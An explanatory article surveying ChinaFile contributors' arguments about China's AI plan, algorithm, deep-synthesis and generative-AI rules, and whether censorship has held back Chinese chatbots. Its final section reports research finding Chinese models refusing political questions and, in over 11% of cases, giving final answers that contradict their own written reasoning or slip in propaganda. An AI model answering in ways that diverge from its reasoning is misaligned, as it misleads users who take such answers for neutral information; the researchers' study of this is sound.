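# What ChinaFile's Contributors Have Argued About China's AI Rules

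## What is ChinaFile, and what do China's main AI rules say?

ChinaFile is an English-language online magazine about China, published by the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation in New York. It is funded by grants and donations rather than advertising. Since 2017 its contributors, mostly journalists, academics and policy analysts, have occasionally written about how the Chinese government plans, regulates and censors artificial intelligence (AI) and data. Over the same period, the government moved from a national plan for AI to binding rules on recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, then chatbots and other generative AI. Many of the contributors' disagreements depend on details of those documents, such as who has to register, what a company must filter and how large the fines are.

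### The magazine and its formats

ChinaFile opened on 5 February 2013. *ChinaFile Launch* invited the public to an Asia Society event that evening, where six current and former New York Times correspondents would talk about reporting from Beijing. The society's launch-day announcement, *Evan Osnos*, called the magazine the brainchild of Orville Schell, the journalist and historian who runs the society's Center on U.S.-China Relations.

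How much weight a piece deserves depends partly on its format. In a ChinaFile Conversation, the editors pose a question about recent news and several invited specialists each answer in a short signed comment. They often disagree, and nobody writes a joint conclusion. A Viewpoint is a signed opinion essay, while features are longer and usually based on reporting. Interviews run as questions and answers, and since July 2022 several have appeared under the heading "Notes from ChinaFile", which the editors created for shorter items. A few pieces came from partners, such as a 2020 feature on automation from the think tank New America and a 2019 essay on social credit from the magazine Logic.

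The editors use the heading "ChinaFile Recommends" for links to other outlets' stories. These links appear in the same topic lists as the magazine's own work, but they aren't evidence of what anyone argued in ChinaFile. ChinaFile's list for 2018, for example, includes "The AI Arms Race", from the Financial Times, and an item from Wired on Chinese schoolchildren as a "secret weapon" in AI.

### The 2017 AI plan

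The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), twelve days later. The plan sets national targets but does not impose the kind of specific duties on companies that the later rules do.

| By | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
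|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Initial AI laws, and the ability to assess AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading, with China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive AI laws |

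The last column shows that regulation was on the timetable from the start, though it gets less attention than the money. The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it called for companies, not ministries, to choose the technical routes. It looked forward to AI that would help officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and so keep society stable, and it warned about lost jobs and violations of privacy. The text supports both readers who see an industrial policy in the plan and those who see a programme of social control.

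### The algorithm provisions

The first of the binding rules, the algorithm provisions, came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021 and signed the final text with three other agencies on 31 December, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) by Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. The provisions have been in force since 1 March 2022 and cover software that ranks, filters, personalises or generates what people see online, as well as software that dispatches drivers and couriers. Sheehan notes that they never use the term "artificial intelligence". He traces them to the Communist Party's worry that news apps were taking control of which stories people read. The text supports his account, since it requires companies to promote "mainstream value orientations" on front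 pages and in lists of hot searches.

*Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives the articles in full. Under Article 17, a company must offer users either a version that does not target their individual characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. Once a user turns it off, the company must stop using it immediately. Users can also delete the tags a company has attached to them for targeting.

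In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, doubted that this would change much on an app like Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Explicit tags explain only a small part of what Douyin shows. How long someone watches each video matters at least as much, and a user who turns personalisation off has little reason left to open the app. Toner was commenting on the draft, but the final article has the same problem.

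Article 20 protects gig workers. Companies that assign work by algorithm must safeguard workers' pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours and rewards. Sheehan connects the article to a 2020 magazine investigation that set off a public outcry by describing how delivery apps' route and time calculations endangered couriers. Article 20 sets no minimum delivery time or pay formula. It also has no penalty of its own, and the provisions refer officials to other laws instead. A company that violates Article 17 and then refuses to correct itself, by contrast, risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the provisions.

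Those fines are tiny for a large platform, though higher than the 30,000 yuan maximum that Rogier Creemers of Leiden University found in the draft. Creemers also noted that the rules bind companies that offer internet services and do not address the government's own use of algorithms. The final text is weaker than the draft in at least one respect, because regulators deleted a ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags, according to Toner and colleagues.

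The algorithm registry was the part that later mattered most. Within ten working days of starting a service with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a company must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display on its site or app. The same companies must undergo a security assessment. According to the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, 85% of new entries before April 2023 were for personalised recommendation or for search and filtering. After that, the number of generative algorithms grew more than tenfold, and the registry became a tool for supervising language models. Sheehan notes that the CAC's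 next rule, on synthetic media, had amended the registry in the meantime. Its Article 19 extended the duty to file to firms that supply the technology behind such services.

### The deep synthesis provisions

The CAC's next rule dealt with images, sound, video and text that software makes or alters. A draft appeared on 28 January 2022, three agencies signed the final version on 25 November, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. Sheehan writes that Chinese technology companies had pressed for the phrase "deep synthesis" because "deepfakes" sounded more ominous. The phrase is also broader. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a copy of the English text in an online archive of AI laws, defines it to include everything from face-swapping to question-and-answer dialogue. The rule therefore already covered chatbots when the agencies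 signed it, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The rules require two kinds of label. Under Article 16, companies must attach a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything their users generate or edit, and they must keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the output might confuse or mislead the public. The services it lists include writing and dialogue that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. For other services, companies only have to give users a way to add a label. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing or hiding the marks.

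The provisions also prohibit using these tools to produce anything Chinese law already bans, to endanger national security or to "harm the image of the nation", a phrase they leave undefined. They separately ban fake news. Companies must verify each user's identity, for example by phone number or identity card, before letting that person publish. They must review what users put in and what the tools produce, by machine or by hand, and keep a library of features for recognising illegal and "negative" content. If a tool edits faces or voices, the company must prompt the user to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent.

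### The interim measures

ChatGPT's success led Chinese companies to rush out competitors, and the CAC published a draft rule for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies, including the CAC, released the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, on 10 July. The measures have applied since 15 August 2023.

AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It does not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. It also covers foreign services that people in mainland China can use, and the CAC can ask other agencies to block those that do not comply.

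Under Article 7, companies must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Article 4 requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Party's official list of civic virtues. It also bars obscenity, discrimination, "fake and harmful information", and material that incites subversion or separatism. Article 9 makes the company responsible as a producer of online content. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, find this responsibility hard to define because the user's prompt triggers each answer.

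Sun and Zeng also compared the April draft with the July text. The draft required companies to ensure that training data was authentic and accurate, which nobody who trains a model on the open internet can do. The final version requires only that they make an effort. The draft gave companies three months to prevent illegal output from recurring, while the final version still requires them to correct the model but sets no deadline. It also makes the exemption for internal research and use explicit, and drops both the ban on profiling users from what they type and the fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Three new articles promote innovation, shared computing power and public training data.

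The removal of the fines matters less than it seems to, because under Article 21 officials first apply existing statutes that carry their own penalties. These include the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 (PIPL), China's main data privacy statute. Not every change favoured companies, either. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 as newly entitling inspectors to the actual training data and algorithms, where the draft had asked for descriptions. The English text only partly supports that reading, since it has companies "explaining" their data and algorithms and supplying any necessary technical and data support.

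Sun and Zeng say the text probably changed because of comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes close to the government. The evidence is circumstantial: the critics objected, and the final wording met many of their objections. The political limits on content remained.

### One chatbot, from laboratory to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China. The interim measures do not apply while only the company's engineers use the model. They apply once the chatbot launches publicly, and because Article 7 covers pre-training, the company needs a lawful source even for text it may have collected a year earlier.

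The company must then complete a security assessment and enter its algorithm in the registry if its chatbot can shape public opinion or mobilise people. None of the three rules defines that test, so a company whose chatbot answers open questions from the general public would be rash to assume it is exempt. The rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch, but the filing seems to work more like a permit. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to serve the public by 4 September 2023. App stores must also check filings, so it is hard for a company to reach customers without one.

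Because the chatbot imitates human conversation, the company should also tell users plainly, wherever they might be misled, that a machine is writing. If the product generates images too, Article 12 of the interim measures requires the company to label them under the deep synthesis provisions, which call for a visible label and a technical mark.

The company must keep filtering content for as long as the service runs. If a user asks for a pamphlet urging the overthrow of the socialist system, the company has to screen both the request and the answer. If a pamphlet gets through, the company must stop the output and delete it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds that the user is breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report that too. Article 17's switch-off requirement would apply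 if the company added a personalised news feed to the app. Article 20 would apply only if the company started dispatching couriers.

If a company sold the same model to a bank for use only by the bank's staff, the interim measures would not cover that use. The rules are less clear if the bank puts the model on its public website, because the measures count both firms as "providers" and do not divide the duties between them. The Asia Society's paper identified this gap early. It also found a similar gap for developers who release models for others to download and run (now called open-weight models). These developers cannot see what others do with their models, but the measures do not give them lighter duties.

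Beijing has since added to these rules. Labelling measures in force since 1 September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Separate measures on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the law's first article on AI.

### ChinaFile's own pieces

As of June 2026, ChinaFile's technology listing has no piece whose title is specifically about the algorithm provisions, the deep synthesis provisions or the interim measures. The magazine was covering other subjects when the rules came out. Its only ChinaFile Conversation of August 2021 was about the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. In December 2022 it published pieces on mosques and monasteries and on China's standing in Southeast Asia, and on 10 July 2023, the day the interim measures appeared, it ran a feature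 by Eva Xiao on unemployment. Contributors discussed regulation as part of wider questions about technology companies, privacy, surveillance and censorship, as these selected pieces show.

| Date | Format | Title | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2018 | Conversation | *China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?* | Several contributors | Data collection and AI |
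| 22 April 2019 | Viewpoint, from Logic | *The Messy Truth About Social Credit* | Shazeda Ahmed | Errors in reporting on social credit |
| 4 February 2020 | Feature, from New America | *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation* | Muyi Xiao | AI and the labour market |
| 30 October 2020 | Feature | *State of Surveillance* | Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg | Officials' purchases of surveillance technology |
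| 10 July 2021 | Viewpoint | *Why China Is Going After Its Tech Giants* | Charles Mok | The CAC's action against Didi |
| 20 October 2021 | Conversation | *Tightening Up* | Xibai Xu, Jude Blanchette and others | The wave of new regulation |
| 22 March 2022 | Conversation | *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?* | Graham Webster, Helen Toner and others | Technical standards |
| Between September 2023 and March 2024 | Interview | *What's Behind China's Laws to Protect Privacy?* | Samm Sacks and Mark Jia | Privacy law in an autocracy |
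| 30 June 2025 | Feature | *The Locknet* | Jessica Batke and Laura Edelson | The online censorship system |
| 6 March 2026 | Feature | *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* | Wenhao Ma | Censored models abroad |
| 12 June 2026 | Conversation | *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* | Chris Li, Lizzi C. Lee and others | AI rules in China and the United States |

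## What did contributors think Beijing wanted from AI and from regulating it?

A year after the State Council released the 2017 AI plan, ChinaFile's editors asked five specialists about the future of AI and big data in China, and whether Chinese companies would overtake Silicon Valley. Their answers, published on 30 July 2018 as *China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?*, mostly discussed what Beijing wanted AI for. The CAC drafted its first rule on algorithms three years later. By 2021 the magazine was asking why the government had turned against the companies building AI.

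### Five answers in 2018

Andrew Batson, an analyst of the Chinese economy, thought the plan suited the stage machine learning had reached. Most experts, he wrote, credited the leap in performance around 2014 and 2015 to greater computing power and more structured data rather than new concepts. If progress depends on buying computers, collecting data and paying people to train algorithms, a government can speed it up. A government can't tell researchers how to make a theoretical breakthrough, but its plan can signal that a sector deserves money. Batson added that this match between China's strengths and the field's needs might not last.

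Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, later supported the argument from experience. ProMarket (2022) quotes him calling the plan "a big marker" that stimulated investment, public-sector adoption and the founding of companies. According to Virgilio Bisio in the Conversation, then an analyst at The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, Chinese firms received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017 and American firms 38%. The American share had been 77% in 2013. These figures can't show how much the plan contributed. It came out only in July 2017, so part of the shift probably came before it.

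Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, gave the state less credit. Beijing had labelled Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek a "national team", but she thought they had become leaders mainly through their own efforts and were only now receiving state support. She described a mix of public and private effort that resembled earlier American practice. Baidu, for instance, led a national deep learning laboratory with two universities as partners. Sheehan similarly recalled that officials were not always involved in the companies' daily operations.

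Bisio wrote mainly about a white paper on AI standards that China's standards administration released in January 2018. The paper acknowledged that existing consent rules were inadequate, because AI can infer facts about many people from one person's data. Bisio gave the example of online lenders who harass a late payer's friends with automated calls. He expected the government to ban such practices while continuing to combine its own records about citizens. Police in Shenzhen were already showing jaywalkers' faces on large screens, and authorities in Xinjiang were using similar technology to far more chilling effect.

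The first half of that forecast held up well. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires companies to have a person's consent, or another legal ground, to use that person's information, so a borrower can't consent on behalf of a friend.

Lotus Ruan, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, saw surveillance as central to what Beijing wanted from AI. Ruan cited 2016 statistics indicating that most of the government's domestic investment in big data had gone to public security projects. Spending is better evidence of official priorities than promises in a plan, though these figures cover a single year and a wider category than AI. Ruan also argued that companies had made profiling easy. WeChat combined many services in one app, and in Guangdong province it had begun to offer a digital version of the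 state identity card. SenseTime, an AI company, was selling software to screen out sensitive text as well as pornographic and violent video.

Jeff Cao, whose ChinaFile biography lists him as a senior fellow at Tencent's research institute, counted "relatively loose Internet regulation" among China's advantages, along with government support and a huge market. That remark about regulation was the first part of the Conversation to go out of date. Even at the time, Cao also wanted legal and ethical rules, because he thought algorithms that few people understand would soon run much of society. He thought China still lagged far behind the United States in chips, core algorithms and top talent.

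### Robots for a shrinking workforce

Xiao (2020), in *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*, gave China's ageing population as one of the main reasons planners wanted AI, a reason none of the five mentioned. After nearly four decades of the one-child policy, the working-age population was falling. The average factory wage had risen 64% in five years, to $3.60 an hour in 2016. Shen Kaikai, who employed about 250 people making parts for diesel generators in Zhejiang province, told Xiao that he struggled to hire more. When a machine took over some of his workers' tasks, he moved those workers to other jobs.

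Shen also had good reasons to automate slowly. His existing machines cost 50,000 yuan each, while an imported replacement cost 4 million yuan, and he said government support would cover less than 1% of the cost. The new machine would make the same product, so his revenue would barely rise. Trained staff were also scarce, although the number of vocational schools with courses on industrial robots had grown from two in 2013 to 634 in 2019.

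Xiao reproduces an official forecast of "talent shortages" in ten industries. The forecast looks more alarming than it is, because each shortage is the predicted workforce minus the 2015 workforce. That is the number of people the planners hoped to add, with no allowance for anyone who trained in the meantime.

The feature relies heavily on two interviews, one with Shen, who ran a fairly small factory, and one with Zhou Shuopeng, who sold robotics courses and equipment and said that nobody in China feared unemployment from industrial robots. Xiao was more cautious than Zhou and warned that a faster transition could still eliminate jobs. Most of her evidence concerns industrial robots, but it points to an economic motive for Beijing that has little to do with surveillance or beating the United States.

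### The Didi case

Didi, the ride-hailing company, raised about $4 billion when it listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review on 2 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Spotlight on the Emerging Chinese Data Protection Framework*. On 4 July the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, alleging serious violations in its collection of personal information.

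Charles Mok, an internet entrepreneur and former Hong Kong legislator, argued in his Viewpoint of 10 July that China's leaders cared only about keeping control of the companies "and all their data", not about privacy. His main evidence was the timing of the CAC's probes, which also covered a recruitment site and two truck-hailing apps whose owners had listed in the United States the month before. Mok inferred that Beijing feared American regulators might force such companies to hand over data that the Chinese government regarded almost as a state asset.

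Mok also saw a message to Chinese citizens that the era of letting some people get rich first had ended. He saw a third, less direct message to Western governments. He reasoned that if Washington copied China's tough treatment of technology companies, American innovation would suffer more than China's.

The case ended a year later with a fine of about 8 billion yuan, over 4% of Didi's annual revenue. In *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector*, Brussee called it the first time the CAC had shown its strength as a protector of personal data. Like Mok, he suspected that the real motive was national security, and he thought this might explain why the regulator kept the details secret. The timing may have another explanation. Fergus Ryan, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, wrote in ChinaFile that October that regulators had scrambled to react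 because Didi was racing to list before it had met its obligations.

Mok claimed that the campaign would do little harm to China's technology industry, but this soon looked doubtful. By the spring of 2022, senior officials were publicly trying to reassure investors.

### What contributors made of the crackdown

Ryan was one of four contributors to ChinaFile's *Tightening Up*, the Conversation of 20 October 2021 about new restrictions on lending, tutoring, entertainment and other areas. The others were Xibai Xu, who was completing a doctorate on how the Chinese state regulates social organisations; Jude Blanchette of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington; and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch. Xu also contributed to ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?*, published on 19 May 2022, alongside Ruihan Huang, Graham Webster and Rui Ma, who advises investors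 on Chinese technology.

The algorithm provisions were still a draft during the first Conversation and in force by the second, but only Webster mentioned them.

| Contributor | Date | Main explanation | AI, algorithms or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mok | July 2021 | Control of companies and their data | Data |
| Xu | October 2021 | Inequality, regime security and ideological control | Data held by companies, surveillance |
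| Blanchette | October 2021 | Xi Jinping is improvising from fixed assumptions | None |
| Wang | October 2021 | Social protection that keeps people within the system | Privacy law, surveillance |
| Ryan | October 2021 | Separate, often overdue actions that arrived together | None |
| Ma | May 2022 | Catching up with oversight in developed economies | Privacy rules, in passing |
| Huang | May 2022 | Monopolies and public complaints | None |
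| Webster | May 2022 | New laws, punishment of defiant companies, closer supervision | Data laws, algorithm provisions |
| Xu | May 2022 | Moving money and engineers into manufacturing | AI as a favoured industry |

The 2021 contributors disagreed about how far Beijing was following a plan. Xu compared technology bosses with the local strongmen Chinese rulers had long tried to suppress, and thought the Party wanted to turn private business into "a docile tool". Blanchette agreed that the changes went well beyond ordinary regulation but doubted that Xi Jinping knew where they would lead. He pictured a leader with huge authority and poor information, making one decision after another based on a few convictions, such as the supremacy of the Party and the hostility of foreign powers. Ryan advised readers to examine each action separately, because a single explanation would obscure the different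 reasons behind them.

Wang's comment bears most directly on the later AI rules. Beijing was writing laws to protect consumers' privacy and gig workers' rights while it built a mass surveillance system and arrested people who organised gig workers. She thought these policies complemented each other because the Party could offer people some protection as long as they didn't challenge it.

By May 2022, contributors were discussing whether Beijing was easing its crackdown. Huang believed the crackdown had ended because it had largely achieved its aim of correcting monopolistic behaviour. Ma likewise thought most of the "rectification" was complete. Xu expected the campaign to continue, perhaps more subtly. All four contributors expected the rules to stay in place.

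Webster gave the most useful account of how the rules would work. Five years after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, a survey of American companies had found none that had undergone the reviews the law required for sending certain data abroad. He argued that a Chinese rule can go unenforced for years and still shape how companies behave and give regulators a tool to use later. He added that the CAC had made enforcing the algorithm provisions a priority for 2022. The regulator had ordered its provincial offices to run a campaign that April, as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022) records.

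In his second comment, Xu wrote that Beijing restrained online services, which absorbed capital and engineers, and favoured AI, robotics and semiconductors, which supported manufacturing. He also predicted that any sector able to "change how people think" would come into conflict with regulators. His distinction between restrained and favoured sectors soon became awkward, because chatbots are a form of AI and can also change how people think.

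### Why an authoritarian state passes privacy laws

On 16 October 2023 ChinaFile published *What's Behind China's Laws to Protect Privacy?*, in which Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese data policy, interviewed Georgetown law professor Mark Jia. Sacks began with the apparent contradiction that China limits what companies do with personal data while the state keeps unchecked powers of surveillance. Jia agreed that the laws preserve a broad "exceptional zone" for intelligence, policing and the suppression of unrest, but he pointed out that the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) also applies to state bodies. In one case, a county agricultural bureau had published the personal information of over 1,000 farmers along with their machinery subsidies, and a local prosecutor got it to fix the problem.

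Officials in Henan province did much worse during the pandemic, when they gave red health codes to people whose bank deposits had been frozen, to stop them travelling to a protest. Jia thinks such scandals help explain why the law covers the state at all. So far, he said, prosecutors have mostly pursued government bodies for careless publication, not deliberate abuse.

Jia (2024) argues in *Authoritarian Privacy* that the digital economy, influence abroad and national security together give "only a partial story" of China's motives for its privacy laws, and that public anger about the misuse of data deserves more attention. By acting against data thieves, companies and local officials, the central government can present itself as the public's protector, as it has done over food safety and pollution. This may also soften criticism of its own spying, so in Jia's view the privacy laws help to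 maintain the surveillance state.

As evidence, Jia told Sacks that Party reports, legislative documents and state media present PIPL as protection for citizens and barely mention geopolitics, although officials rarely hide geopolitical ambitions elsewhere. This shows how the leadership wanted people to see the law, but it is weaker evidence of why they passed it, because a government concerned mainly with security would also have good reason to advertise those benefits.

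Enforcement is a better test of Jia's argument. If officials want credit for protecting people, they should publicise their victories. In Hangzhou, a prosecutor sued a short-video app over children's privacy, and the settlement required the company to compensate children's charities and apologise in a state-owned newspaper. That case fits the argument well. The Didi case fits it less well, because the CAC announced a huge fine but withheld details that might have impressed the app's users.

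The protection may still matter to the people who receive it. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's China centre told Reason that most people in China never expect to face a police investigation but do expect to live much of their lives through online services. But they can lose a case when the state has an interest in it. A court in Shandong refused to make a pharmacy delete a customer's information because local pandemic rules did not allow it.

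Sacks noted that economic goals had long restrained the harshest data rules and asked whether they still would. Jia thought a worsening economy might lead Beijing to relax enforcement, but he did not expect it to become as lax as before, because central leaders had learned how risky it was to leave ambitious entrepreneurs in charge of so much sensitive data.

### How the explanations fare against the rules

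The text of a rule can't prove its drafters' motives, but an explanation of those motives is weaker if it leaves whole articles unexplained. Social control explains a large part of the algorithm provisions. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 6 tells companies to spread "positive energy", and Article 13 forbids them to carry news from outlets the state has not approved. Article 14 bans them from manipulating search rankings or trending topics to influence public opinion. Registration and security assessments also depend on political influence, and danger to couriers or shoppers does not trigger them by itself.

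A desire for control does not explain why Article 8 prohibits algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, or why Article 21 stops companies from using shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. These protections were not incidental to a censorship rule. A week before the CAC published its draft, the legislature had adopted PIPL, whose Article 24 also bans unreasonable price discrimination and lets people refuse decisions that significantly affect them if a company makes those decisions by automated means alone. Article 11 of the interim measures (in AGORA's copy) forbids chatbot companies from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping identifiable records of what users type.

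Neither the protections for couriers and shoppers nor the main political duties, in Articles 6, 11 and 13, carry a fine of their own. The penalties are therefore not evidence that the drafters cared more about propaganda than about couriers and shoppers.

Jia's explanation accounts for both the protections and the gaps in them. PIPL lets an organisation use personal information without consent when its legal duties require it, and drops the duty to inform people where another law requires secrecy. But a government that sincerely wanted to protect consumers and also keep its surveillance powers could have written the same text. Neither PIPL nor the AI rules end the police spending that worried Ruan in 2018.

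Industrial policy was less evident at first. Article 1 of the algorithm provisions mentions the "healthy development" of internet services last, after socialist values, security and citizens' rights. The interim measures, written a year and a half later, put it first and give development equal weight with security. They also encourage home-grown algorithms and chips. But the language on innovation is less binding, mostly "encourage" and "promote", whereas companies "shall" uphold the Core Socialist Values. This is roughly what one would expect from Xu's two categories for a technology that Beijing wanted to build and also saw as a political risk.

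The mix of aims may partly reflect which agencies helped write the rules. Article 15, which bans using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour, was not in the CAC's draft and appeared once the market regulator had joined as a signatory. Webster, who summarised the changes for DigiChina, thought the article probably reflected that agency's role. The agencies behind the interim measures include the economic planning commission, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Ryan's advice to look for a separate logic in each action is therefore worth applying to individual articles too.

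## Have censorship and content rules held back Chinese generative AI?

In 2023 many observers expected censorship to keep Chinese chatbots well behind ChatGPT. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, thought Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT" for that reason. The reporter Wenhao Ma recalls the prediction in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, a feature published on 6 March 2026, and argues that it no longer holds.

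Early evidence supported the pessimists. When the search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, it showed only pre-recorded demonstrations. Testers then found that Ernie refused questions about the Tiananmen crackdown or human rights in Xinjiang, and sometimes restarted the chat. An earlier chatbot, ChatYuan, lasted six days before its Hangzhou developer suspended it on 9 February 2023 with a notice that cited violations of regulations. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* connected the suspension to a viral answer in which ChatYuan gave a gloomy view of China's economy. That connection is a guess, since the notice named no particular answer and a later notice mentioned only system maintenance.

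The pessimists argued, roughly, that removing politically risky text from training data leaves a model less to learn from. They also argued that a chatbot is less useful if it keeps refusing questions, and that filters and the people who run them cost money. One Weibo user joked that a Chinese company matching ChatGPT's 500 or so staff would need 5,000 censors.

### How the state and companies divide the work

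Jessica Batke, a ChinaFile editor, and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, spent 18 months investigating online censorship for *The Locknet*, published on 30 June 2025. Their *Executive Summary* divides the system into three parts. State equipment inspects and blocks traffic that crosses the border. Companies censor their own platforms on the government's behalf. The third part works offline, through regulations, punishments and social pressure. Traffic between Chinese users and a chatbot hosted in China doesn't need to cross the border, so censoring the chatbot is mostly the company's job.

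The government seldom tells companies exactly what to remove. In *II. Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson cite studies showing that blocklists differ between companies and change over time, which suggests that each company writes its own. They think this suits Beijing, because a company with an official list could defend itself by saying that the material it left up wasn't on the list. A company that has to guess may delete too much to be safe. But companies also want to keep their users, and research found that the social network Weibo sometimes disobeyed directives for commercial reasons. To check on companies, the CAC hired a research institute in 2020 to build a system that would post illegal material on commercial platforms and test how they responded.

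A chatbot company can censor at two stages. During training, it can restrict what the model learns or teach it to give approved answers. During a chat, a separate filter can check the question and the answer for sensitive words and cut off the conversation. Batke and Edelson call this filter a "post-training" mechanism, though AI developers use that term for the later stages of training itself. The filter does not operate on foreign servers, so people who run the model abroad avoid it, but any censorship introduced during training remains.

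### What the models say

Censorship has clearly changed what Chinese models say, and refusals are only part of it. Ma reports that three researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 sensitive questions to R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. R1 left fewer than 2% of them unanswered, but in more than 11% of cases its final answer did not match the question or its own written reasoning. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, told Ma that "soft censorship" and propaganda-like language were more common than refusals. She worried that users would mistake such answers for neutral information.

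In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026), Pan and Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. These differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain them. CEIAS, a think tank in Central Europe, puts the refusal rates in this study at 30–60% for Chinese models and 0–3% for Western ones.

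Those rates are hard to compare with the 2% for R1 because the Californian researchers tested a single model with different questions and counted only complete stops. The newer study's questions also can't cover subjects that became sensitive after June 2023, when Pan and Xu compiled them.

Ma and *The Locknet* differ slightly on Chinese models run outside China. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and Ma writes that running a downloaded copy is an effective way around censorship, though some bias is hard to remove. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity offered a version it said it had modified to remove both the censorship and the bias. Batke and Edelson, in *V. The Locknet Leaks Out*, emphasize the remaining bias more. A downloaded model may still treat the Party as the best source of accurate information, and Nvidia software built on a DeepSeek model described Taiwan's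 "reunification" with China as unstoppable.

Later testing supports their caution. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them. Running a model abroad seems to remove refusals more reliably than it removes the slant.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Comparisons between Chinese and American models may therefore understate how far Chinese information controls reach.

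### How capable they are

The prediction about capability has held up badly. DeepSeek said it had built R1 to perform comparably to American models for a fraction of what American companies were spending. By the time Ma wrote, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted six Chinese models among the 20 most intelligent, and nine among the top 15 that anyone could download. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* harshly criticizes censorship in three leading Chinese chatbots but says their technical skills rival ChatGPT's.

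Batke and Edelson conclude that Chinese models now perform well enough that any loss of quality from censorship is "no longer a concern". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because good test scores show that censorship did not prevent strong models, but nobody can compare DeepSeek with an otherwise identical model that its developers never censored. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, told Ma that censorship distorts the data a model learns from, so false information can spread into non-political subjects. Neither Ma nor *The Locknet* tests that claim, and a general ranking could easily miss a small loss of this kind.

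Censorship probably weakens Chinese models only slightly, at least on the tasks used to rank them. A live filter does not change the underlying model, and most text about programming, mathematics or engineering contains little that a censor would want to remove.

Compliance was also cheaper than the Weibo joke implied, because much of the workforce already existed. Batke and Edelson cite more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship-related work between 2015 and 2022, and more than 3,000 companies that supply such workers to other firms. Language models reduce the cost further. Batke and Edelson explain in *VI. The Future of the Locknet* that older software searched for forbidden words, while a language model can assess a word in the context of a whole discussion. They expect this to help small companies most. People will still have to review content, because users keep inventing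 new meanings for words and the government keeps changing what it wants removed.

According to CEIAS, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before a public launch by November 2025. Many companies were evidently able to comply, but these figures exclude any that gave up before completing registration.

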